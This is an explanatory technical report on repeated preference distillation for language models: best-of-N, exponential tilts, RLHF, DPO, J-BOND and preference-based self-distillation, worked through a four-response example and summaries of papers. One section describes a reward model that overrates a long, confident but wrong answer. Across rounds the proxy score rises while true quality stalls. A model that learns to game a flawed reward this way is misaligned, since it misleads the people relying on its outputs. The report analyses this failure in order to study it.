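# Repeated distillation of preferred outputs into a language model: do the rounds compound alignment gains or drift?

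## What is a preference-shaped distribution, and what does it mean to distil it?

Repeated distillation of preferred outputs is a family of methods for training a language model on its own better responses. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, people or a scoring program judge them, and further training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the winners. Machine-learning researchers call this last step distillation, which means teaching a model to reproduce directly what a slower or more demanding process produces. The improved model can then supply the samples for another round, and developers can run as many rounds as they like.

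A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For a given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write, and the user gets one random draw from it. Changing the model's behaviour means moving probability from some responses to others.

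Suppose a model can give only four responses to a prompt, far fewer than a real model could. It gives response A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3, C with 0.2 and D with 0.1. The responses deserve scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the most common response is the worst. The mean score is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.00.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody hands the developers those scores. People find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to grade each on a stable scale, so the usual raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. The label comes from a person or, increasingly, from another AI model. To get from pairs to scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952 for contests between two players. It gives each response a score r and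 sets

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

When two responses have equal scores, each wins half of their comparisons. With a gap of 1, as between C and D, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 it wins 95%.

A reward model is a neural network that learns r from many such pairs. Training adjusts it so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the judges made. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that the data determine the scores only up to an added constant, because the formula uses only the differences between them. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

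Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, trained a reward model on a public collection of about 112,000 comparisons, and it picked the response that people had chosen in 75% of held-out pairs. The misses presumably come partly from disagreement among people and partly from plain error. A single score per response also cannot express a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) therefore starts from a general rule for which of two responses wins, one that does not rely on scores. This report distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the number the training loop raises, from the true reward, which is the human preference it stands for. In the four-response example they coincide for now.

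### Three ways to shape the distribution

Each method draws samples from a model, called the anchor, and shifts probability toward the samples with higher rewards. The shifted distribution is the target. In the first round, the anchor is the reference model, which has usually been fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. Three recipes for the target recur in the literature.

Best-of-N is the simplest. It draws N responses, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example with N = 2, A is kept only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The probability that neither draw is C or D is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and subtracting 0.16 leaves 0.33 for B. In the same way, C gets 0.9² − 0.7² = 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32, and D gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The mean reward rises from 1.00 to 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.19 × 3 = 1.54.

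Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for responses without ties:

best-of-N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the probability that a fresh draw from the anchor scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a Google DeepMind method for distilling best-of-N, gives an equivalent formula that multiplies each response's old probability by a factor. For N = 2, the factors in the example are 0.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9. No factor can exceed N, so a response that the anchor gives once in a million draws reaches at most two in a million after one best-of-2 selection, however good it is. The formula depends only on the order of the rewards. If D scored 300 instead of 3, the four probabilities would not change.

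The exponential tilt does use the size of the reward. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/beta) and divides by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

tilt(y) = anchor(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

With beta = 1, the four weights are 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01. Dividing each by their sum, 4.70, gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43, and a mean reward of 2.08. A very large beta leaves the anchor nearly unchanged, while a beta close to zero puts almost all the probability on D, as would giving D a score of 300.

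The tilt owes its central place to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots on preferences. RLHF looks for the model with the highest mean reward, minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference model. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over responses drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The tilt is the exact solution of the RLHF problem. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved a matching result, that a tilt has a higher mean reward than any other distribution within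 a given KL divergence of the reference model.

The third recipe puts a fallible person where best-of-N has a perfect ranking. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for a prompt, the user enlarges one, and many of the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public training set called JourneyDB. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this with an extension of Bradley-Terry to K samples, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce:

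P(user picks yₖ) = exp(r(yₖ)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K))), with k between 1 and K

The user usually, but not always, picks the better sample. For D and K = 2, the probability becomes 0.1 × 2 × (0.4 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.17. The bracket adds up D's chances of being chosen over each possible second sample, weighted by how often that sample occurs. Again, no response's probability can increase by more than a factor of K.

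| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| User's choice, K = 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| Tilt, beta = 2 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| Tilt, beta = 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 2.08 | 0.54 |

Best-of-2 and the tilt with beta = 2 reach almost the same mean reward, and the tilt moves slightly less far from the anchor, as the optimality result requires. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is itself a tilt, with beta = 1/(N − 1) and a reward that is roughly the logarithm of a response's rank among the anchor's samples. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, this tilt suppresses bad responses more than it promotes outstanding ones. They conjecture that this property, together with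 the fact that best-of-N doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, makes it less vulnerable to flaws in a reward model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the user's choice also approaches a tilt as K grows, the one with beta = 1 in the last row of the table, whereas best-of-N approaches always choosing D as N grows.

Beirami and colleagues proved that log(N) − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N from its anchor. Researchers had long used it as the exact value. For N = 2 the formula gives 0.19 nats, while the true divergence in the example is 0.16. The error is larger when the best response is already fairly common under the anchor. In the example, the divergence can't exceed 2.30 nats, its value when the model always answers D, but the formula grows without limit as N increases.

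In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues criticise the objective behind the tilt. They argue that adding a KL penalty to a reward has no real theoretical justification, and that the objective pushes models toward giving one fixed answer. They propose instead to use the comparisons to estimate an ideal language model, whose probabilities are assumed to determine which response wins. The push toward one answer is clear in the example if the penalty is removed, because the best policy is then to give D every time, even if a fair share of people would have picked C.

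### What the student adds

A developer can use best-of-N without training anything. The service generates N answers to each question and shows only one, which takes roughly N times as much compute as generating a single answer. Distillation moves that extra compute into training. The developer trains a second model, the student, until its single draws follow the target distribution. The student usually starts as a copy of the anchor. A perfect student of best-of-2 in the example would answer A 16% of the time and D 19% of the time, without a second draw or a reward model.

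Distillation also makes it possible to repeat the process. Selection alone doesn't change the model's weights, so later samples come from the same distribution. Once a student has learned the selected distribution, it can become the next anchor, and the next selection starts from 1.54 instead of 1.00.

A student rarely matches its target exactly, so the direction of the KL divergence matters, because KL is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ student), averages over the target's responses. If the student never gives a response that the target sometimes gives, the penalty is infinite, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains. The student therefore has to cover everything in the target, even if that means putting some probability on poor responses in between. Reverse KL, KL(student ‖ target), averages over the student's responses. Responses the student never gives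 contribute nothing, so it can concentrate its probability on one of the target's peaks and leave out the rest.

The difference is easy to see in an extreme case, where the student can only ever give one of the four responses and its target is best-of-2. Forward KL is infinite whichever response it gives. Reverse KL is −log of the target's probability for that response, which is 1.83 nats for A, 1.11 for B, 1.14 for C and 1.66 for D. Training on reverse KL would therefore settle on B, the most likely response under the target, and the mean reward would be 1.00, the same as before selection. *CoDMD* (2026), on video generation, proves more generally that if a target consists of separate clusters and the student can represent only one, minimising reverse KL selects the cluster with the most probability.

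The choice of divergence would not matter if the student could match the target exactly, because both divergences reach zero at that point. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) makes this point, then compares four divergences on thirteen alignment tasks with real models, which don't match the target exactly. No divergence was best on every task. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason why models that miss the target tend to produce too little variety. A model can give a single response reliably by favouring one token at each step, but to spread its probability over many good responses in the right proportions, it has to get the balance right at every point where they branch. The argument is qualitative, but it suggests that a student struggling to match the target under reverse KL will also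 vary its responses too little.

### Where the idea came from

The cycle of improving and then imitating comes from game-playing programs. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tried it on Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite edges. Their expert was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations before each move, and their apprentice was a neural network that picked a move immediately. After training on the search's choices, the network won 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search towards promising moves, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations had won only 56%. The stronger search could then train a stronger apprentice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi,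 reached superhuman play with the same loop. In all these games the rules determine who has won, so the result used to judge play is always correct.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, saw this as a possible route to safe AI. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he reasoned that if someone could find a way to improve a model while preserving its alignment, repeating it would yield a model both powerful and aligned. In the scheme, which became known as iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) got the scheme to work on five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-coded rule in place of the person. The scheme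 uses no outside reward. Preference distillation keeps the loop but brings back an outside reward, which is now a learned estimate. The plainest version is reward-ranked fine-tuning, introduced by Dong and colleagues in 2023, which samples K responses per prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, fine-tunes on the selected responses, and repeats until the reward stops rising. A year later, Sessa and colleagues built the moving anchor into the method.

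### Two things that could compound

Suppose now that the reward model overrates D, scoring it 3 because it is long and confident, while people who checked the answer would score it −3. Selection runs exactly as before, so D's share rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and the mean proxy reward from 1.00 to 1.54. The mean true reward was 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.40 before selection and is 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 − 0.19 × 3 = 0.40 afterwards. The gain from producing B and C more often offsets the loss from producing D more often, and the next round starts from a student that gives D nearly twice as often as before.

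Repeated distillation can therefore compound gains, as it did in Hex, with each student supplying better samples than the last and selection picking out the best of them. It can also compound drift, because the reward model's mistakes, a shrinking range of answers and habits that nobody selected for pass from each student into the next round's samples, where training reinforces them. The reward score can rise in either case, or when both happen at once.

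## How does one round estimate the target and update the student?

In the four-response example, we can compute the target exactly because the table lists every response with its probability and reward. No such table can exist for a real model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Developers therefore draw a small sample of responses, estimate from it how the target differs from the anchor, and adjust the student's weights to match.

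### Drawing the samples

Selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the preferences can directly affect behaviour only on the prompts the developer chooses. The developer also chooses how many responses to draw for each prompt. More draws help because training can only promote responses that have been sampled. Response D has probability 0.1, so four draws miss it 66% of the time and sixteen miss it 19% of the time.

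Raising the temperature makes rare responses easier to find. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature, then renormalises. If each of the four responses were a single token, a temperature of 2 would raise D from 0.10 to 0.16 and lower A from 0.40 to 0.33, and sixteen draws would then miss D only 6% of the time. But the samples would come from a flatter distribution than the anchor's. Unless the developer corrects for this, the target is a reweighting of the flatter distribution.

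Samples can come from the anchor or the student, depending on the method's training objective. The two models are usually identical when the round begins, but they diverge as training proceeds. Developers can generate anchor samples once and reuse them until the anchor changes, but student samples go out of date with every update. The choice affects training time, because generating text token by token takes most of the time in this sort of training.

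### A constant that nobody can compute

Z, the constant that normalises the exponential tilt, is a sum over all possible responses. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which of two responses is more probable under the target. A method needs Z only to calculate the target probability of a particular response.

Z is also the average of exp(reward/beta) over draws from the anchor, but estimating it by sampling can take an impractical number of draws. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated that it would take about 10^40 samples if rewards followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and beta were 0.1, a common setting. The exponential rises so steeply that nearly all of Z comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above average, which sampling almost never produces.

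Importance weighting replaces the normalizing constant Z with a sum that is easy to compute. The developer draws K responses, gives each the weight exp(reward/beta), and divides each weight by the sum of all K. The resulting probabilities are those Luce's rule gives for a user who picks one of K pictures, so when K is small they fall as far short of the true tilt as the user's choice did. This gap closes slowly as K grows if the best responses are rare.

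Rejection sampling gives exact draws from the tilt. It keeps each anchor sample with probability exp((reward − highest possible reward)/beta) and discards the rest. In the example with beta = 1, it always keeps D, and keeps C 37% of the time, B 14% and A 5%, so one kept response costs 4.3 draws on average. For a real model nobody knows the highest possible reward, and a strong tilt would discard almost everything. (Many papers also use the name "rejection sampling" for simply keeping the best of N.)

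Another way out is to change the reward so that Z becomes known. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the share of anchor responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, the anchor or the reward model, and the average becomes a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/beta) dq = beta × (exp(1/beta) − 1)

For beta = 0.1, the normalizing constant is about 2,200. A top-ranked response should then become about 10 times as probable as it was under the anchor (exp(10)/2,200), and a median response should fall to 7% of its probability under the anchor. Training uses regression to adjust the student until its log-ratio to the anchor matches the target for each response. Matrenok and colleagues tried this on LeetCode programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7%,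 while the best method that learns from pairs reached 30.2%.

That method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and it makes Z cancel. Taking logarithms in the tilt formula gives

r(y) = beta × log(tilt(y) / anchor(y)) + beta × log Z

Subtracting the same equation for a second response removes the last term, so a difference in rewards depends only on two probability ratios. DPO puts the student in place of the tilt and inserts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the margin and the loss are

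m = beta × [log(student(y⁺) / anchor(y⁺)) − log(student(y⁻) / anchor(y⁻))]

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Developers can train on this loss with ordinary labelled pairs and no separate reward model. But the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that both probabilities can fall while the gap widens, and the lost probability then goes to responses outside the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that the loss does not promote a high-reward response that is missing from the data.

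Normalising token by token is also possible, because summing over 100,000 possible next tokens takes little compute. *AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model with DPO and uses its log-ratio to the reference model as the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that RLHF with this reward is equivalent to distilling, at each token, from a teacher whose logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) are a weighted combination of the DPO model's and the reference model's. If the DPO model's weight exceeds 1, the teacher goes further than the DPO model in the direction DPO took. They set the amount of extrapolation separately for each token, because a single setting would push some tokens too far and others not far enough.

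### Why a large N magnifies error

Computing the best-of-N target requires each response's quantile but not Z. The usual Monte Carlo estimate of the quantile of y is the share of k responses sampled from the anchor that score no higher than y. Ignoring ties, best-of-N multiplies the probability of y by N × quantile^(N − 1), so the estimate, including any error, is raised to the power N − 1.

With N = 16, a response whose true quantile is 0.90 should become 16 × 0.90^15 = 3.3 times as likely. Estimating the quantile as 0.95 raises that factor to 7.4, which is 2.25 times the correct value, and estimating it as 0.85 lowers it to 1.4. These errors don't cancel, because the two factors average 4.4, a third more than the correct value. With N = 2, estimating 0.90 as 0.95 changes the factor only from 1.8 to 1.9.

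Errors of this size are common because, with 16 samples, the standard error of a quantile near 0.90 is 0.075. In 19% of cases, all 16 samples score no higher than y, so the estimate is 1 and the factor is 16, nearly five times the correct one.

To test how many samples are enough, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, compared quantile estimates from small samples with estimates from 600 samples on 5,000 movie-review prompts. A statistical test found a difference on 6.1% of prompts with 5 samples, 1.1% with 100 and none with 250. The 6.1% figure is weak evidence that 5 samples are enough, because the test can detect only very large differences with so few samples. On the prompts where it found one, the two estimates differed by 0.63 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also compares the quantiles, not their fifteenth powers. Amini and colleagues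 used 200 samples per prompt in their main experiments, though with N = 10 a student trained on 32 samples per prompt stayed competitive.

Sessa and colleagues also tried training a second language model to predict quantiles. It needed only one anchor sample per prompt at each step because it could apply what it had learned from similar prompts, and the resulting student came about as close to its target as one trained on Monte Carlo estimates. But their main answer to the problem was to keep N small and repeat the round, since applying best-of-2 to a student that has perfectly learned best-of-2 gives best-of-4.

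### Updating the student

Training changes the student's parameters in small steps along a gradient. The vector ∇ log student(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. The gradients of both KL divergences are averages of this vector over responses, but they use different samples and weights.

In forward KL, KL(target ‖ student), the weights of the model appear only in log student(y), because the target stays fixed. Hence

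∇ KL(target ‖ student) = −average over target samples of ∇ log student(y)

Stepping against this gradient makes the target's samples more probable. For best-of-N, the student is fine-tuned on the winners exactly as it would be on human demonstrations, as in Dong et al.'s reward-ranked fine-tuning. This doesn't require quantiles, but each training example requires N draws from the anchor.

Reverse KL is the sum of student(y) × (log student(y) − log target(y)) over all responses. Here the weights affect both the student's probability in front and the logarithm inside the bracket. The contribution from the logarithm is zero, because the student's probabilities always add up to one and their changes must cancel. What remains is

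∇ KL(student ‖ target) = average over student samples of (log student(y) − log target(y)) × ∇ log student(y)

If the target is a tilt, substituting its formula gives

−(1/beta) × average over student samples of [r(y) − beta × log(student(y) / anchor(y))] × ∇ log student(y)

The log Z term disappears, again because it is a constant multiplied by the average of ∇ log student(y), which is zero. This is a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning. The student writes a response, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the response if the score is high. Subtracting the average score of the other responses in the batch makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. For best-of-N, the reward is roughly the logarithm of the quantile and beta is 1/(N − 1).

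Suppose the student in the example starts as a copy of the anchor, has one adjustable logit per response, and is trained toward the best-of-2 target. In the first step, forward KL pushes the four logits by −0.24, +0.03, +0.12 and +0.09, which are the differences between the target and anchor probabilities. Reverse KL pushes them by −0.29, +0.08, +0.13 and +0.08. Both mainly lower A's logit, but reverse KL raises the logit of B, the most likely response under the target, nearly three times as much as forward KL does.

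A Jeffreys divergence weights forward KL by 1 − w and reverse KL by w, and its gradient is the same weighted average of their gradients. Sessa and colleagues compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Their student was a T5 language model already fine-tuned to summarise, and the reward model scored summaries on whether the article supported them. They set N = 8 and estimated each quantile from 16 samples. The student trained on forward KL alone (w = 0) got lower rewards than the other two. The student trained on reverse KL alone (w = 1) reached high rewards but matched the target less well by forward KL. With w = 0.5, the student came close to the target by both measures and reached rewards similar to those of reverse KL alone. The same pattern held for N = 4 and N = 16.

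These experiments measure how well each objective reproduces a target, and they use the same reward model for training and evaluation. They do not establish that people would prefer the summaries.

Amini and colleagues also got poor results with forward KL. On movie reviews, where the reward was a classifier's probability that the review was positive, fine-tuning on winners gave a poor balance between reward and distance from the reference model. Their own method, variational best-of-N, uses only reverse KL and optimises it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. N enters only as an exponent, so raising it requires no extra samples but magnifies the error in the quantiles. They trained many models with each of four methods and identified those that no other model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Half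 of these were variational best-of-N models, 42% came from DPO, and 4% came from ordinary RLHF with PPO. When mean reward replaced win rate, variational best-of-N again made up 50%, while PPO rose to 33% and DPO fell to 10%. Best-of-N without distillation still outperformed all the students.

On summaries of Reddit posts, Amini and colleagues tested the students more strictly by scoring them with a larger reward model that was not used in training. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1.

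### J-BOND: a round with three samples per prompt

Sixteen or 200 samples per prompt are expensive for a large model. J-BOND, the practical version of Sessa and colleagues' method, uses three. For every prompt in a batch, one step runs as follows:

1. The student writes one response, y, and the anchor writes two.
2. The reward model scores all three. The better anchor response is an exact draw from best-of-2, and its ∇ log student gives the forward-KL part of the update.
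3. The student's response receives a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm subtracts log(student(y) / anchor(y)) and, optionally, the batch average from this reward. The result multiplies ∇ log student(y) and gives the reverse-KL part.
5. The two parts are averaged with equal weight, and an optional extra penalty discourages distance from the anchor.
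6. The anchor's weights then move a small fraction of the way towards the student's.

The penalty stands in for the logarithm of the quantile, which two samples cannot estimate usefully. If y has quantile q, both anchor responses beat it with probability (1 − q)², so its expected reward is −log 16 × (1 − q)². Sessa and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to make this correct for a median response. Such a response loses to both samples a quarter of the time, and a quarter of −log 16 is −log 2, the logarithm of 0.5. At other quantiles, the match is approximate:

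| Quantile of the student's response | Ideal reward, log q | Expected J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The approximation is close over most of the range, but it penalizes the worst 1% of responses far too little. Each reward is very noisy because it can take only two values, so the method averages over many prompts. Sessa and colleagues used batches of 128. Google used J-BOND to train several of its open models, including the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 1.1.

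### When the target comes from a better-informed copy

In all the methods so far, a reward determines which responses gain probability. On-policy self-distillation instead gets its target by prompting the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution to the problem. This prompted model is the teacher, and the student learns to match it without seeing that information. Early versions minimised a KL divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions at each token of the student's own responses.

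Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that a step on reverse KL can lower the student's mean reward even when the teacher's is higher. Suppose an excellent response earns 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0. The student gives them with probabilities 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, for a mean of 0.35. The teacher's probabilities are 0.55, 0.001 and 0.449, for a mean of 0.55. Because the teacher almost never gives the mediocre response, reverse KL quickly removes probability from it. In the proof's idealised update, 72% of that probability goes to the bad response and 28% to the excellent one, so the mean reward falls.

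A step on forward KL moves the student's probabilities directly towards the teacher's, which raises the mean reward whenever the teacher is better. This failure also cannot occur in the first step of a best-of-N round when the student and anchor start out identical. Best-of-N multiplies probabilities by factors that rise with the reward, so the outputs that the student gives too often relative to the target have low reward on average.

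Agrawal and colleagues built a method on the forward objective. On four science subjects, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 76.1% after five hours of training with it, compared with 73.0% with an earlier reverse-KL method. The new method also gives early tokens credit for what happens later in a response, so the change of divergence may not account for the whole gain.

Yu, Liao and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and TikTok introduced Preference-Based Self-Distillation (PBSD) in a May 2026 paper of the same name. They argue that a teacher of this kind is fallible and that the student should instead aim to surpass it. PBSD uses the RLHF objective with the teacher in place of the reference model, so its optimum is the teacher's distribution reweighted toward higher-reward responses. They prove that this optimum scores at least as well as the teacher on that objective,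 and strictly better unless all the teacher's responses earn the same reward.

Training, however, uses no reward. For each problem, the teacher writes one response and the student writes another. PBSD treats the teacher's response as preferred and applies the DPO loss, with the teacher as the reference model. It then takes one gradient step and draws new pairs.

### Do the pairs contain a preference?

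DPO's derivation assumes that someone compares two responses and that the better one tends to win. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes the standard procedure, in which a Bradley-Terry model labels two existing responses. In PBSD, the label depends only on whether the teacher or the student wrote the response, so the teacher's response counts as preferred even when it contains a mistake and the student's is correct.

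What the loss learns from such pairs follows from Bayes' rule. "Preferred" and "written by the teacher" mean the same thing in this data, so the best possible prediction for responses a and b is the probability that the teacher wrote a and the student wrote b. That probability is σ(log(teacher(a)/student(a)) − log(teacher(b)/student(b))). The quantity that takes the place of the reward is therefore log(teacher/student), and the optimum of the loss is

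target(y) ∝ teacher(y) × (teacher(y) / student(y))^(1/beta)

where "student" is the version that wrote the rejected responses. The same formula follows from a theorem of Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, on DPO with preferred responses from the reference model and rejected responses from another model. They also confirmed in small synthetic tests that DPO finds the predicted target.

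This formula includes no independent judgement of quality. Suppose the student gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the extra context changes them to 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. With PBSD's default beta of 0.1, the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is 2 for D, is raised to the tenth power, and the target gives D a probability of 92%. It would do so even if D were wrong.

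In practice, PBSD never trains to this optimum, because the student changes after every step and the rejected responses change with it. The student can stop changing only when the target equals the current student, and the formula then requires the student and teacher to be identical. *From r to Q*, a 2024 analysis of DPO, leads to the same conclusion by a different argument. When preferred responses come from the reference model, the student's average log-ratio on them is minus a KL divergence, so it is at most zero, and it equals zero only if the student equals the reference. The fixed point of PBSD is thus the plain teacher, as in KL matching, rather than the reward-tilted teacher of the derivation.

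The pairs still carry useful information, but it comes from the worked solutions. Yu and colleagues checked majority answers to 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The untrained student got 19 right, and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, got all 30. On the 11 problems the student missed, it makes sense to prefer the teacher's response. On the other 19, both usually reach the right answer, so the label rewards whatever else distinguishes the responses of a model that has seen the solution. Training also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, while the evaluation allowed about 38,900, so many pairs presumably ended before either response reached an answer.

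A rough calculation suggests that the loss instead amounts to fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, the forward-KL update that Agrawal and colleagues recommend. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.188 nats per token between student and teacher. This adds up to about 190 nats over 1,024 tokens, which gives a typical starting margin m of −19 or lower when beta = 0.1. The loss weights each pair by σ(−m), which is practically 1 at such margins, so all pairs count equally. The push away from the student's own fresh samples then averages out to zero, as in the derivation of reverse KL, leaving only the fine-tuning.

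The results fit the simpler reading, under which beta mostly rescales the gradient. The optimiser that Yu and colleagues used largely cancels such rescaling. Raising beta from 0.02 to 0.5 lowers the exponent in the formal target from 50 to 2, yet the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on three competitions moved by at most 1.6 points.

The experiments compared PBSD with six other methods on three sizes of Qwen3, each trained for 500 steps. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, scores each answer to a problem against the average for a group of answers. OPSD, an earlier form of self-distillation, trains the student to match the teacher token by token. The mathematics figures below are averages over three competitions, and the tool-use figures are the share of tool calls that were correct.

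| Model and task | Untrained | GRPO | OPSD | PBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 61.5 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| 4B, mathematics | 60.9 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| 1.7B, mathematics | 37.3 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| 8B, tool use | 61.3 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| 4B, tool use | 45.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| 1.7B, tool use | 36.9 | 42.9 | 37.2 | 44.7 |

PBSD had the best average in every row, but in mathematics it led the closest of the six methods by 0.4 to 1.0 points. On the tool-use test, which has 94 examples, its leads of 1.1 to 3.2 points amount to one to three correct calls. Stability is a clearer advantage. On AIME 2025, OPSD peaked early and declined, while the 8-billion-parameter PBSD model scored 71.0% after 500 steps and 71.6% after 1,000. Refreshing the teacher from the student every five steps, which brings the method closer to a repeated loop, lowered the 4-billion-parameter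 model's average from 64.0 to 63.4.

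## Where would repeated rounds lead if each were carried out perfectly?

In a perfect round, the developer knows the target distribution without sampling error, the student matches it exactly, and the reward ranks responses just as people would and never changes between rounds. No real loop meets these conditions, but the ideal case shows what repetition does in the absence of errors. In that case, the outcome depends mainly on whether the anchor moves.

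With a fixed anchor, every round has the same target. In the four-response example, best-of-2 selection from the original model gives D a probability of 0.19. A perfect student reaches 0.19 in the first round and stays there. An imperfect student might reach only 0.15 at first and close the gap in later rounds. Its reward would then rise from round to round, but never above the target's. Similarly, in standard RLHF the student keeps generating new samples, but the KL penalty is always measured against the original model, so the optimum does not change.

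With a moving anchor, each round's student becomes the next round's anchor, so the target moves too. If a model gives D with probability 0.19, best-of-2 selection raises that to 0.34, and the next round starts from 0.34.

### How rounds combine

For best-of-n, the combined effect of several rounds follows from one fact about maxima. As before, F(y) is the probability that a draw from the original model scores no higher than y. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)^n. Selection doesn't change how the responses rank, so a second round raises this probability to the power n again. After M rounds it is

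F(y)^(n × n × … × n) = F(y)^(n^M)

which is the value for a single best-of-n^M selection from the original model. Sessa and colleagues built their moving-anchor method on this rule. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one best-of-1,024, but the developer draws 20 responses per prompt instead of 1,024.

Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/beta), up to a normalising constant, so t rounds multiply it by exp(t × r/beta). This is equivalent to a single exponential tilt with beta divided by t. Since a user's choice among K samples approaches a tilt with beta = 1 as K grows, Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t rounds of training on users' favourites approach RLHF with beta = 1/t, even though nobody computes a reward or a penalty.

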